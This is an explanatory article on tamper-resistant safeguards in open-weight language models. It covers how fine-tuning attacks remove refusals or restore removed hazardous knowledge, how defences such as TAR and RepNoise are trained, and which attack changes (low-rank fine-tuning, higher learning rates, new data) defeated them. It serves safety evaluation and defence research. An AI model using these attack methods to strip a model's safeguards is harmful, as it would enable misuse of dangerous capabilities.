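# Judging Claims of Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight AI Models: Measured and Real Attacker Effort

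## What a tamper-resistance claim says and what a test of it can show

Tamper resistance is the degree to which a safeguard in an AI model survives deliberate changes to the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and which determine what the model does. It matters mainly for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, run and change. The developer of such a model may have trained it to refuse questions about making pathogens, or tried to keep that knowledge out of it. But a user can train the model further on examples they choose (fine-tuning), and ordinary safeguards quickly fail. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, note that "a few steps of fine-tuning" can remove refusal training.

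Researchers have proposed dozens of methods for building safeguards that last longer, each with a claim about how much attack it withstood. Those claims have a poor record. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that papers proposing a defence often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, but that the best defences have lasted only several hundred steps of fine-tuning when outsiders tested them. Even when all the experiments behind a claim are sound, the claim can be wrong about how much effort an attacker needs.

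### Weights, steps and fine-tuning

A language model has billions of weights, and training sets them by repeated small corrections. The training program runs the model on a batch of examples and computes a loss, a single number that is large when the model's predictions are far from the examples. It then computes the gradient: for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. Finally it moves every weight a short distance in the direction that lowers the loss. One such update is a step. In its simplest form a step is

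$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, g_t$$

where $\theta_t$ stands for all the weights after $t$ steps, $g_t$ is the gradient, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets how far each step goes. With a learning rate of 0.00002 and a gradient of 2, a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.49996. If the learning rate is too small, a thousand steps change almost nothing. If it is too large, the steps overshoot and wreck what the model had learned.

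The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into updates. Hardly anyone trains language models with the bare formula above. The usual choice is AdamW, which scales each weight's update using running averages of its past gradients and of their squares, so that a weight with consistently large gradients does not get proportionally large updates. A schedule varies the learning rate during the run. Typically, the rate climbs from near zero during a warm-up and then slowly decays.

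Fine-tuning is the same procedure applied to a finished model with far fewer examples. Full fine-tuning can change all the weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to some of the weight matrices. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has 16.8 million weights, a rank-16 correction has 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 trainable numbers, less than 1% as many. LoRA therefore needs much less memory, which appeals to anyone working with a single graphics card.

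Qi and colleagues describe each of their attacks on one defence by seven entries: the data, the learning rate, the schedule, the optimiser, the number of steps, the batch size, and whether the fine-tuning is full or low-rank. An attacker can choose all seven. A complete set of entries is an attack setting, and changing any entry makes it a different attack, which may have a different outcome.

### What a developer can no longer do after release

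A company that keeps its weights private can use many safeguards outside the model, such as filtering inputs and outputs, checking who its customers are, watching for misuse and closing accounts. It can also withdraw a release. Casper and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew after outside evaluation found excessive sycophancy and encouragement of self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than 3 million downloads a month at the time of their paper, because releasing a new version would not delete the old copies.

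The other outside safeguards also stop working. A developer can ship a content filter with the weights, but the filter is a separate program that the user can choose not to run. The model runs on the user's own machine, so the developer receives no logs and has no account to close. The only remaining protection is whatever the developer has built into the weights, which the attacker can edit. Casper and colleagues conclude that an attacker can undo any model's safeguards with enough fine-tuning on enough data, and that defenders can only hope to make the job "sufficiently onerous". In practice, then, a claim of tamper resistance is a claim about how much effort an attack takes.

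### Refusing and not knowing

Safeguards inside the weights come in two broad types. Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests, but the model keeps the relevant knowledge, so an attacker only has to undo the refusals. Knowledge removal tries to delete the knowledge itself. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) argue for removal on the grounds that a model without the knowledge can't give a useful answer even if a user tricks it into cooperating.

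Developers can try to remove dangerous knowledge after training or before it. Unlearning trains a finished model further to destroy its competence on a topic, while data filtering removes dangerous documents from the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered the training data for models of 6.9 billion parameters. The stricter version of their filter discarded about 8% of the documents in the main training set. An attacker who wants the missing biology back has to teach it to the model, which should take more effort than changing the model's behavior.

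That reasoning holds only if the knowledge is gone. Qi and colleagues propose testing this by fine-tuning the model on data that contain nothing about the topic and seeing whether the ability returns. If it does, the safeguard had only hidden the knowledge. TAR and RepNoise, two defences designed to remove harmful information, both failed this test.

Filtering dangerous information out of the training data, however carefully, also doesn't stop a model from using that information when it appears in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still do this, for instance when a search tool had fetched the information.

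### What the tests measure

The standard test of whether knowledge has been removed from a model is WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the benchmark by Li and colleagues. Its questions are multiple choice with four options, so guessing scores 25%. The full benchmark, which also covers cybersecurity and chemistry, had 4,157 questions in its first version and 3,668 in a later one. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each one. The questions leave out the most dangerous material, since publishing it would help attackers. They cover its precursors, components and closely related topics, such as general methods for reconstructing viruses, so the test measures dangerous knowledge only indirectly. Li and colleagues regard a low score as a sign that the model probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, but a high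 score does not show that a model is dangerous, because the model may be unable to combine the facts into a workable sequence of steps.

Even a low multiple-choice score needs careful interpretation, because a model can be bad at producing the right letter for reasons unrelated to what it knows. Qi and colleagues tested an early release of the TAR model that scored about 25% in the usual format, in which the tester compares the probabilities the model assigns to the letters A, B, C and D. When they put the same questions in the model's chat format and took the answer from its full written response, the score rose above 45%, with no change to the weights.

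For refusal, a common measure is the StrongREJECT score, from Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. The benchmark has 313 forbidden requests in six categories, among them illegal goods, disinformation and violence. A second language model grades each answer on whether it refuses, how specific it is and how convincing it is:

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

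"Refused" is 0 or 1. Specificity and convincingness are each rated from 1 to 5, then rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A compliant answer rated 3 for specificity and 5 for convincingness scores (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75. Refusals and compliant gibberish both score 0.

The gibberish matters because earlier tests counted every non-refusal as a success for the attacker. Souly and colleagues had people rate 1,361 responses and compared those ratings with the scores from automatic graders. A simple search for refusal phrases overstated harmfulness by 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, while their own grader was off by 0.01 on average. A high StrongREJECT score after an attack means that the model has stopped refusing and still writes coherent answers. It provides little evidence of expert knowledge of pathogens, because the benchmark uses requests that anyone with internet access could answer well within an hour,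 which keeps it safe to publish.

The remaining measurement is general capability, usually accuracy on a broad exam such as MMLU, which spans 57 subjects, or its successor MMLU-Pro. Some papers also measure trainability, meaning how well the protected model still learns harmless tasks. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), a defence paper, reports harmfulness, capability and trainability separately. A separate trainability result is useful because many legitimate users download open weights to fine-tune them.

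### The claim written out

Let $\theta$ be the protected model and $a(\theta)$ the model that results from attack $a$. Let $H$ be a harmfulness score and $C$ a capability score. A tamper-resistance claim then has the form:

$$\text{for every } a \in A \text{ with } \mathrm{cost}(a) \le B: \quad H(a(\theta)) < h \ \text{ or } \ C(a(\theta)) < c$$

A tamper-resistance claim means that after any attack from the set $A$ within the budget $B$, the model is either still below the harmfulness threshold $h$ or so damaged that its capability has dropped below $c$ and it is no longer much use to the attacker. An attack succeeds when it brings the model to $h$ or above while keeping its capability at $c$ or above.

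*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) gives the attacker a budget of training steps and the defender a threshold of acceptable harmfulness. It calls resistance strong if no number of steps can push the model past the threshold, and weak if that takes at least a stated number of steps. It also requires the defence to work against harmful data the defender never had, and to leave the released model about as capable as the original.

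The last requirement is that the model be capable enough before any attack, $C(\theta) \ge c$. Without it, a useless model could satisfy the claim. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), who introduced TAR in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that a developer could get strong tamper resistance by overwriting the weights with noise. Every attack within a modest budget would fail, because the weights would hold no capabilities to recover.

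Burglary-resistant safes carry claims of this form, and Qi and colleagues offer them as a model. A TL-15 rating means that a safe withstood expert attackers with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. ULSE's *Standard for Burglary-Resistant Safes* (2005) restricts the TL-15 test to the door and front face. Resistance to attack through the body requires a different rating, TL-15X6, and further classes cover torches and explosives. American Security Safes' *A TL Rated Safe Guide* adds that the safe fails if two testers open the door or make a hole of at least six square inches, that the clock runs only while tools are at work, and that the testers have the manufacturer's drawings. So $A$ is a list of tools applied to the front of the safe, $B$ is 15 minutes of working time, and $h$ is an open door or a six-square-inch hole. There is no $c$, presumably because a solid block of steel is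 obviously a poor safe and no test is needed to rule it out.

A buyer who sees a "TL-15" rating on a safe knows that the rating does not cover blowtorches. Readers of papers on tamper resistance often have to work out for themselves which attacks a claim does not cover.

A paper that says its model "resists fine-tuning" will have tested a few dozen settings at most, though the phrase sounds as if it covers all fine-tuning. Other changes to a model can also damage its safeguards. Casper and colleagues list pruning (deleting some of the weights), merging with another model and quantization (storing the weights at lower precision) among them, and note that researchers have not yet studied these adversarially alongside tamper-resistant training. If a claim doesn't specify the set of attacks $A$, readers will tend to assume it covers anything an attacker might do, which nobody has tested.

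An unstated or badly stated budget causes a similar problem, because the units are easy to confuse. A step on a batch of 64 examples processes twice as much data as a step on a batch of 32. Casper and colleagues compare examples in the defence papers with steps in the outside tests. At a batch size of 32, ten thousand examples are about 313 steps, so some of the gap between developers and outsiders may be a difference in units. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) restates the same comparison with steps on both sides, which makes the gap look wider. A large number of steps also doesn't mean that an attack is difficult. Casper and colleagues remark that an attack of thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

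The choice of harmfulness threshold $h$ can by itself determine whether a safeguard passes a test. Qi and colleagues report that one of the attacks in the original TAR evaluation raised the model's WMDP-Bio score from about 25% to about 45%. The safeguard withstood that attack if $h$ is 50%, but not if it is 30%. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* suggests setting the threshold at the harmfulness of the original, safety-trained model before any attack. It also mentions a laxer option, requiring only that the attacked model be less harmful than an undefended model after the same attack, but does not call that an actual defence.

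Leaving out $c$ causes an error in the other direction, because testers may then count an attack as a success even though it ruined the model. To avoid this, Hossain and colleagues accept only attacks that lower the model's MMLU-Pro score by no more than 10% of its original value.

O'Brien and colleagues come fairly close to the TL-15 standard. They claim resistance to fine-tuning on biothreat-related text for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). They measure the result on named tests, and they say in the same abstract that information in the prompt gets around the safeguard. They may not have tried enough settings within those limits, but the claim is specific enough to show what evidence would disprove it.

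The comparison with safes makes AI models look more secure than they are. A safe that resists burglars for fifteen minutes is worth buying because an alarm may bring the police in ten. Nobody is likely to interrupt a person who fine-tunes a downloaded model at home, and a failed attempt wastes only computing time, since they can start again from a fresh copy of the weights. A burglar also has to open each safe separately, whereas someone who strips the safeguards from a model can upload the result for others to download. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models already exist in versions fine-tuned to disable their safeguards.

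### Real effort and measured effort

Suppose a claim does state all four terms. What can testing establish about it?

Let $S$ be the set of all successful attacks open to an actual attacker, whether or not anyone has thought of them yet, and let $T$ be the set of attacks the testers tried. Real effort is the cost of the cheapest attack in $S$. Measured effort is the cost of the cheapest attack in both $S$ and $T$, that is, the cheapest success among those tried:

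$$R = \min_{a \in S} \mathrm{cost}(a), \qquad M = \min_{a \in S \cap T} \mathrm{cost}(a)$$

Every attack in $S \cap T$ is also in $S$. The minimum over a set can never be higher than the minimum over a part of it, so

$$R \le M$$

Real effort can never be higher than measured effort. The two are equal if the testers happened to find the attack that requires the least effort. Otherwise, real effort is lower, and it can be lower by any factor. Further testing can only reduce $M$ or leave it unchanged, which is one reason the numbers in defence papers tend to shrink after publication.

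The derivation assumes that an attacker can do whatever the testers did. For open weights and public software this is mostly true. The most likely exception is data, because testers may have a collection of hazardous text that an attacker would struggle to assemble. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much of an obstacle that is. An attacker may also need many failed runs before finding one that works, and $M$ as defined leaves those out. Treating the whole search as a single attack includes them, and the inequality still holds. But once somebody publishes a working setting, later attackers can skip the search and need only one run.

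If all the testers' attacks fail, $S \cap T$ is empty and there is no measured effort. The testers have learned only that these attacks are not in $S$, which does not show that $R$ is large. To show that real effort exceeds some budget $B$, they would need $T$ to contain every attack that requires effort $B$ or less, and Casper and colleagues call exhaustive testing computationally prohibitive. Even a coarse grid over a single type of attack, with ten learning rates, five schedules, four optimisers, five batch sizes, ten datasets and a choice between full and low-rank fine-tuning, has 20,000 settings.

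The following example, with invented numbers, shows how much depends on these definitions. A protected model scores 26% on WMDP-Bio and 62% on a general exam. Its developer sets $h$ = 40%, $c$ = 55% and $B$ = 1,000 steps, and runs four attacks.

| Attack (invented) | Cost in steps | WMDP-Bio afterwards | General examination afterwards | Success? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short run | 200 | 27% | 61% | No |
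| High-learning-rate run | 800 | 52% | 31% | No, capability below *c* |
| Medium run | 1,000 | 33% | 60% | No |
| Long run | 5,000 | 55% | 59% | Yes |

Measured effort is 5,000 steps. No attack within the budget succeeded, and the developer announces that the safeguard resists fine-tuning for 1,000 steps. The same four runs would give a different measured effort if the developer had defined success differently. If the threshold $h$ had been 30%, the medium run would have counted as a success, measured effort would be 1,000 steps, and the claim would be false on the developer's own data. If the developer had kept $h$ at 40% but ignored capability, the high-learning-rate run would have counted, and measured effort would be 800 steps.

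An outsider then tries a fifth setting, with a gentler warm-up and a different dataset. After 120 steps the model scores 56% on WMDP-Bio and 60% on the general examination. The real effort was at most 120 steps all along, about a fortieth of the measured figure, but nothing in the table showed this. The developer could have repeated the short run a hundred times, with the same result each time, without learning that a different setting needed so few steps.

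Testers cannot make $T$ complete, but they can choose it well. Both Qi and colleagues and *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* call for adaptive attacks, which a tester designs after studying how the particular defence works. Testers can also automate the search. Hossain and colleagues ran 40 trials with varied settings for each combination of model and attack method, and kept the most harmful result that satisfied their capability condition. All 21 models they tested, including five with added defences, had a StrongREJECT score above 0.74 under at least one attack. Failed attacks from such a search are better evidence than failed attacks from a handful of default settings, but they still do not establish a lower bound.

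### Accidents and determined attackers

The discussion so far concerns an adversary looking for the easiest way past a model's safeguards. Many people damage those safeguards by accident. For example, a company may fine-tune a model on its customer-service records and make it more willing to answer harmful requests. Qi and colleagues treat preventing such accidents as an average-case safety problem, and stopping a deliberate attacker as a worst-case security problem. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) draws the same line between a "safety regime" and a "security regime".

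Testing a safeguard against accidents requires different evidence from testing it against attackers. For accidents, the relevant quantity is the share of ordinary fine-tuning jobs that break the safeguard, which sampling can estimate. If a developer draws 300 jobs at random from the kinds that real users run and the safeguard survives all of them, a standard statistical rule puts the true failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence. Ordinary users aren't looking for the jobs that break the safeguard, so they will rarely run one. An attacker is looking for those jobs, so against an attacker the same result shows only that 300 particular attempts failed.

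A defence can therefore be useful against accidents and nearly useless against an expert. Rosati and colleagues show this with their method, SpecDef, which alters the weights to make ordinary fine-tuning very slow without changing the model's outputs. They prove that it slows training in the non-adversarial setting, but also that an attacker who knows enough about the method can restore the original speed, though this requires a proportionate increase in the model's size.

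## How defences build in a picture of the attacker

Developers make most defences against fine-tuning by training the model. They write a loss that is low when the safeguard survives some kind of attack, then train the model until the loss is low. To write that loss, they have to decide which data the attack uses, how many steps it lasts and how far it moves the weights. These choices often appear only in an appendix, but they are a good guide to which attacks the finished model will withstand.

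### Self-destructing models

The approach goes back to a workshop paper by Mitchell, Henderson and colleagues (2022), *Self-Destructing Models*. Later papers usually cite the 2023 conference version, which has Henderson as first author. *Self-Destructing Models* notes that open models have made it easier to build new applications, including harmful ones, because users need far less labelled data and expertise than before. To make only the harmful applications hard to build again, it proposes task blocking, which means training a model so that it adapts badly to a harmful task but still adapts well to the tasks the developer wants.

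Meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC) reverses meta-learning, a technique that searches for starting weights from which a few steps of fine-tuning give good results on a new task. MLAC searches for starting weights from which those steps give bad results on a harmful task. In each round, the training program simulates an attacker adapting the model to the harmful task for a fixed number of steps. It measures how well the attacker does along the way, then adjusts the starting weights so that the same attack would go worse.

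*Self-Destructing Models* tested MLAC in a small experiment on a BERT-style model, an early kind of language model. The experiment treated identifying a person's gender as the harmful task and classifying their profession as the wanted one. MLAC largely prevented gender identification without harming profession classification. The paper defines the attacker as a set of adaptation procedures, much like the set $A$ in a tamper-resistance claim, but the training loop can run only a few of these procedures, for a few steps each.

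### How TAR works

Tamirisa and colleagues applied the same idea to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model with 8 billion parameters. They assume the attacker has the weights and can run about 1,000 to 5,000 fine-tuning steps. They exclude anyone willing to spend a large fraction of the original training cost, because that person could train a model without safeguards. The details below are for the version that protects against biological misuse.

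TAR begins with an ordinary safeguard, random mapping, which doesn't have to resist tampering. A language model represents each token at each layer as a long list of numbers, called activations. Random mapping assigns each token a fixed random direction and trains the model so that, on biology text, each token's activations point in its assigned direction. Training on harmless text at the same time preserves the model's other abilities. Random mapping alone lowered the WMDP-Bio score to 27.3%, close to guessing, but fine-tuning attacks raised it again to 61.6% on average.

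The main training then runs for 750 rounds, each starting with a simulated attack called the inner loop. The program picks one of six attack settings and fine-tunes the model for 64 steps. All six use full fine-tuning with AdamW, a batch size of 64 and no warm-up. They differ in learning rate, which is 0.00002 or 0.00004, and in data, which are either one of two biology collections or harmless text followed by biology.

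At several points along this simulated attack, the program computes a tamper-resistance loss. MLAC used the attacker's own loss with the sign flipped, so that the defender does well when the attacker does badly. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the model learned to make the attacker's loss shoot up for the first few steps, but the loss at later steps stayed low. They switched to entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over the possible next tokens. Llama-3 has 128,256 tokens, so entropy peaks at $\ln 128{,}256 \approx 11.76$, when every token is equally likely. If entropy on biology text is still near this maximum after 64 steps of training on biology, the model has learned nothing useful from that training. With this loss, the simulated attacker eventually failed at every step of the inner loop.

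The program must then calculate how to change the starting weights. Doing this exactly would require tracing the effect of each starting weight through all 64 steps, which is impractical for billions of weights. TAR instead treats the attack as a fixed shift $\delta$ added to the weights. It computes the gradient of the tamper-resistance loss at the attacked weights, $\theta + \delta$, and applies it to the starting weights, $\theta$.

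The same update includes a retain loss, which preserves ordinary ability. It combines the usual prediction loss on harmless text with a penalty for activations that drift from those of the model before this stage. The full objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\, \mathbb{E}_{a}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(a(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

where $a$ is an attack drawn from the six settings and the two $\lambda$s set the balance, here 4 to 1 in favour of tamper resistance. The retain loss uses the weights before the attack. Nothing in the objective rewards a model for staying capable after an attack.

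A second version of TAR protects refusals. Its simulated attackers train the model on harmful answers, and its tamper-resistance loss is low if the attacked model is still more likely to refuse than to comply.

### TAR's own red-teaming

The original evaluation in the TAR paper used 28 attackers, most running for 1,000 steps and some for 5,000. After Qi and colleagues found that the result at 1,000 steps depended on the order of the attack data, Tamirisa and colleagues revised the evaluation to use 26 attackers for biosecurity and 24 each for chemistry and cybersecurity, all running for 500 steps.

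| Model | General exam before attack | WMDP-Bio before attack | WMDP-Bio after attack, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 67.3% | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| RMU, the unlearning method of Li and colleagues | 65.8% | 31.2% | 57.7% |
| TAR, 28 attackers | 54.9% | 24.0% | 31.3% |
| TAR, 26 attackers | 54.7% | 28.1% | 35.2% |

Before any attack, TAR lowers the model's score by about twelve points on the test of general knowledge, which is MMLU without the subjects close to biosecurity. But after an attack, the model's average score on hazardous knowledge stays within about ten points of guessing, while models protected by the earlier methods in the comparison all scored above 57%. In the evaluation with 28 attackers, the averages after attack were 27.6% for chemistry and 29.5% for cybersecurity.

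The attackers covered a fair range of settings: four optimisers, three learning rates, three batch sizes, runs with and without warm-up, and both full and low-rank fine-tuning. But most resembled the simulated attacks. Of the 26 attackers on the biosecurity list, 20 used only a biology collection that TAR had trained against, and just two used hazardous text that was not in TAR's training. None had a learning rate above 0.00004, the highest in the simulated attacks.

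The test attacks differed from the training attacks most in length, and TAR did well against the longer ones. An attack of 500 steps is about eight times as long as any simulated in the inner loop. In one run, the attacker's loss stayed above 7 for 1,000 steps. The same attack on a model protected by LLMU, an earlier unlearning method, needed fewer than 20 steps to bring the loss down to the level at which the knowledge usually returns. Tamirisa and colleagues also varied the length of the simulated attacks from 8 to 64 steps and found that training with longer ones made the protection last longer.

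Tamirisa and colleagues admitted several weaknesses in TAR. Low-rank fine-tuning defeated it, and all of its simulated attacks had been full fine-tuning. An earlier version had also failed against an attack that trained on harmless and hazardous text in separate phases. This attack raised the WMDP-Bio score to 58.7% when the inner loop contained no similar attack. When it did, the score was 29.7%, and the average over all 26 attackers fell from 44.9% to 35.2%. Tamirisa and colleagues took this to show that developers can patch weaknesses as they find them, and expected the same approach to work for low-rank attacks. The result also shows how much of TAR's resistance came from including the right attack in the inner loop.

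Tamirisa and colleagues also admit that when TAR kept the WMDP-Bio score low after an attack, the model's general ability was low as well. They regard this as the attacker's problem, but note that an honest user with some biology in their data could ruin the model by accident. Fine-tuning on economics did not cause this problem, and it raised accuracy on economics questions from 59.7% to 64.7% while leaving the WMDP-Bio score at 30.1%.

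The refusal version did much worse. Five attacks trained it for ten passes over 541 harmful conversations, which is about 170 steps at a batch size of 32. Afterwards, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) succeeded 63.9% of the time on average, against 72.5% for the ordinary Llama model after the same attacks. Before any attack, the protected model was easier to jailbreak than the ordinary one, at 31.4% against 14.7%.

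### RepNoise

RepNoise, introduced by Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024) in *Representation Noising*, tries to destroy a model's internal representations of harmful content, without simulating an attack. The method is based on evidence that ordinary safety training leaves these representations mostly intact. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes this as a shift from keeping outputs safe to removing the information behind harmful ones.

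The loss has three parts:

$$L = \ell_{\text{stability}} + \alpha\,\ell_{\text{noise}} - \beta\,\ell_{\text{ascent}}$$

The stability term is the prediction loss on harmless text, and lowering it keeps the model useful. The noise term measures how far the activations on harmful text are from random noise, so lowering it makes those activations more like noise. The ascent term is the prediction loss on harmful answers. It has a minus sign, so training raises this loss and makes the model worse at producing those answers.

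The protection comes mostly from the noise term. Without it, training mainly changed the last layers, and most attacks restored harmfulness to about the level of an undefended model. The full method changes layers throughout the network, and the early ones matter most. When Rosati and colleagues kept the earliest layers fixed during defence training, the protection disappeared.

The RepNoise experiments attacked Llama-2-7B-chat, with and without the defence, by fine-tuning it on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs from the public BeaverTails collection, at three learning rates. With a batch size of 8, that is 125 or 1,250 steps. A classifier then rated the harmfulness of the model's answers from 0 to 1. The undefended model's score rose from 0.05 to between 0.47 and 0.74 after the attacks. The RepNoise model's score stayed between 0.08 and 0.13, and its MMLU score fell from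 46% to 45%.

RepNoise builds in a picture of the attacker through its training data. In the main test, the defence and the attack trained on the same examples, which Rosati and colleagues call the best case for a defender. Attacking with new examples, or even with whole categories of harm left out of the defence training, made little difference. Harmfulness reached 0.14 at most, but all of these examples still came from the BeaverTails dataset. An attack with a different set of harmful questions could break the defence, and a model protected against harmful questions had no protection against training to produce toxic text. Rosati and colleagues also report that attackers could succeed with higher learning rates and more data, and they warn against treating RepNoise as a comprehensive defence.

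At some learning rates, the attack on RepNoise failed because it broke the model. In a wider sweep, the attacked RepNoise model scored 0.00 for harmfulness at learning rates of 0.00004 and 0.00007, but its answers were no longer fluent. The undefended model stayed fluent at both rates and scored above 0.7. Successful resistance in TAR similarly came with low general ability.

### Two strategies

An attacker wants a model that is both harmful and capable, so a defence can work by preventing either. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) sorts fifteen defences into two strategies on this basis. Anchoring is meant to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. Self-destruction lets the model learn it but is meant to make the model lose its general ability in the process.

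They class twelve of the fifteen methods as anchoring, including TAR, RepNoise and, despite its paper's title, MLAC. They classify each method by its main intended effect, though a method can have both effects.

### Four loss templates

Zloczower and colleagues also sort the defences into four templates by the form of their loss. All four contain an alignment loss, $L_{\text{align}}$, which is low when the model refuses harmful requests and handles ordinary ones well. The rest of the loss differs between templates.

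**Robust basin.** The developer trains the model to keep behaving well when something disturbs it:

$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L_{\text{align}}(\theta + \delta) + \lambda L_c(\theta)$$

Here $\Delta$ is a set of permitted disturbances and $L_c$ is the loss on ordinary tasks. Training finds the most damaging disturbance in the set and teaches the model to refuse harmful requests and work properly despite it. Vaccine, for example, disturbs the activations while the model trains on refusals, on the theory that harmful fine-tuning will shift them in a similar way. This approach assumes an attacker whose fine-tuning has no more effect than the disturbances in $\Delta$. Tests of Vaccine in the RepNoise paper fit this assumption well. Vaccine reduced harmfulness from 0.47 to 0.28 after the weakest of six attacks, but made almost no difference after the other five.

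**Information removal.** The developer tries to leave the attacker nothing to work with:

$$L_{\text{align}}(\theta) - \beta L_h(\theta) + \alpha R_{\text{purge}}(\theta)$$

$L_h$ is the model's prediction loss on harmful answers, and $R_{\text{purge}}$ is a penalty for useful structure in the activations on harmful text. RepNoise, the main example, can only scramble the activations that the defender's own harmful examples produce.

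**Look-ahead.** The developer simulates an attack and trains on the outcome:

$$L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda R(\theta'), \qquad \theta' = \text{SimAttack}(\theta)$$

Here $\theta'$ is the weights after the simulated attack, and $R$ penalises whatever the developer does not want in them. TAR and MLAC are defences of this kind. Booster is a simpler case that simulates a single attack step and penalises any fall in the harmful loss. If $g$ is the gradient of the harmful loss, a step of length $s$ straight downhill lowers that loss by about $s\lVert g\rVert$. Penalising the fall therefore makes the slope shallower where the attacker starts, but does not constrain the slope further on.

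The same template, with a different penalty, can make a model self-destruct. CTRAP also simulates one step of harmful fine-tuning, then trains the resulting model to answer ordinary dialogue with a fixed error token. Real harmful fine-tuning is meant to push the model towards the same collapse.

**Coupling trap.** The developer ties progress on harmful data to damage elsewhere:

$$L_{\text{align}}(\theta) + L_{\text{couple}}(\theta)$$

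SEAM, from Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), *Self-Destructive Language Models*, does this through gradients. Let $g_a$ be the gradient on harmful data and $g_b$ the gradient on harmless data. SEAM trains the model so that the two point in opposite directions. If an attacker then takes a step against $g_a$ with learning rate $\eta$, the loss on harmless data becomes approximately

$$L_b(\theta - \eta g_a) \approx L_b(\theta) - \eta\, g_a \cdot g_b$$

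When the gradients are opposed, the product $g_a \cdot g_b$ is negative, so each step the attacker takes raises the harmless loss. If the product is −5 and the learning rate is 0.01, one step adds about 0.05. SEAM also raises the harmful loss before release, so that an attacker needs more of these steps. Wang and colleagues report that weak attacks left their models largely harmless and strong ones made them unusable.

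Their attacker can tune the learning rate and the optimiser, and they also tested low-rank fine-tuning. The attacker has less freedom over data, training only on harmful question-and-answer pairs. In the tests, these came from BeaverTails, the same collection that supplied the defence's harmful examples.

SDD sets a similar trap without calculating gradients. It trains the model to give fluent but irrelevant answers to harmful requests. An attacker who wants relevant answers has to train this behaviour away, which is supposed to damage the model's general ability to follow instructions.

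The table counts the defences in each template and shows what their training covers. A further method combines information removal with look-ahead.

| Template | Defences | What the defence training covers |
|---|---|---|
| Robust basin | 6 | Disturbances up to a chosen size |
| Information removal | 1 | Activations on the defender's harmful examples |
| Look-ahead | 5 | One or more steps of chosen simulated attacks |
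| Coupling trap | 2 | The link between harmful and harmless training at the weights the defender visits |

### Does a finite attacker mean the defence must fail?

Zloczower and colleagues argue from this that every template protects the model against a limited attacker, and that the developer has to fix those limits before release. The attacker then sees the weights and decides how long to train, and nothing maintains the protection during that training. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers, by contrast, can intervene at every step. One of the fifteen defences, Antibody, has a second stage that adjusts how much each training example counts while the customer's job runs, and that stage is useless once the weights are public. Zloczower and colleagues conclude that, with enough training, the model leaves the region the defence was built for and the protection no longer applies.

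Training a defence against simulated attacks of limited length doesn't prove that it will resist a longer attack, but doesn't rule it out either. Suppose two models have been through TAR and have identical losses on every simulated attack. After 64 attack steps, both still lack the biology knowledge the developer wanted to remove. After 500 steps, one still lacks it and the other has recovered it completely. The defence training cannot distinguish between the two models because its simulated attacks stop at step 64.

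Some defences work beyond their training. TAR withstood many attacks that ran eight times as long as its simulated ones, and RepNoise withstood attacks involving categories of harm it had not trained on. This is unsurprising, since all of machine learning depends on models behaving reasonably outside their training examples. An attacker who leaves the protected region also doesn't necessarily get a model that is both harmful and capable. The model may be broken, and repairing it may take little effort or a lot.

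The phrase "with enough training" also leaves out how much training is needed. Any safeguard fails against an attacker with an unlimited budget, but a tamper-resistance claim covers only a limited one, and it takes experiments to find out whether protection runs out after 100 steps or 100,000.

There are still good reasons to expect failure. Training finds whatever solution satisfies the loss, and that solution can be narrow. With TAR's first tamper-resistance loss, for example, the model learned to stop the attacker for only a few steps. Tamirisa and colleagues could see this because their simulation ran for 64 steps and so included the later ones. The training curves would not have shown a weakness that began at step 65.

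An attacker also needs only one setting that works, and so far such settings have not been hard to find. Outsiders broke both TAR and RepNoise with fairly ordinary changes to the attack. When Zloczower and colleagues ran longer attacks on six other defences, harmfulness ended higher than it began in all 72 runs, though in some runs only slightly. One defence kept harmfulness low on one of the four models, but they decline to say whether it would survive an even longer attack, since theirs was finite too. They tested neither TAR nor any information-removal method. On this evidence, it is sensible to assume that a trained defence will fail against a stronger attacker unless its developer shows otherwise, although this is not proven. The argument largely does not apply to data filtering, which does not train the model against an imagined attacker.

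A defence's paper usually describes the attacker it assumes, so a tester can start with attacks that differ slightly from that description. A small difference may be enough. The low-rank attacks on TAR's revised list use the same data, optimiser, learning rates, schedule and batch size as two of its simulated attacks. They differ in length, which TAR mostly withstood, and in being low-rank, which was enough to defeat it.

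## Repeated runs, different software and averaged scores

A defence that withstands an attack can fail against a slightly different one. It can also fail when a tester repeats the same attack with the same settings, because fine-tuning involves chance.

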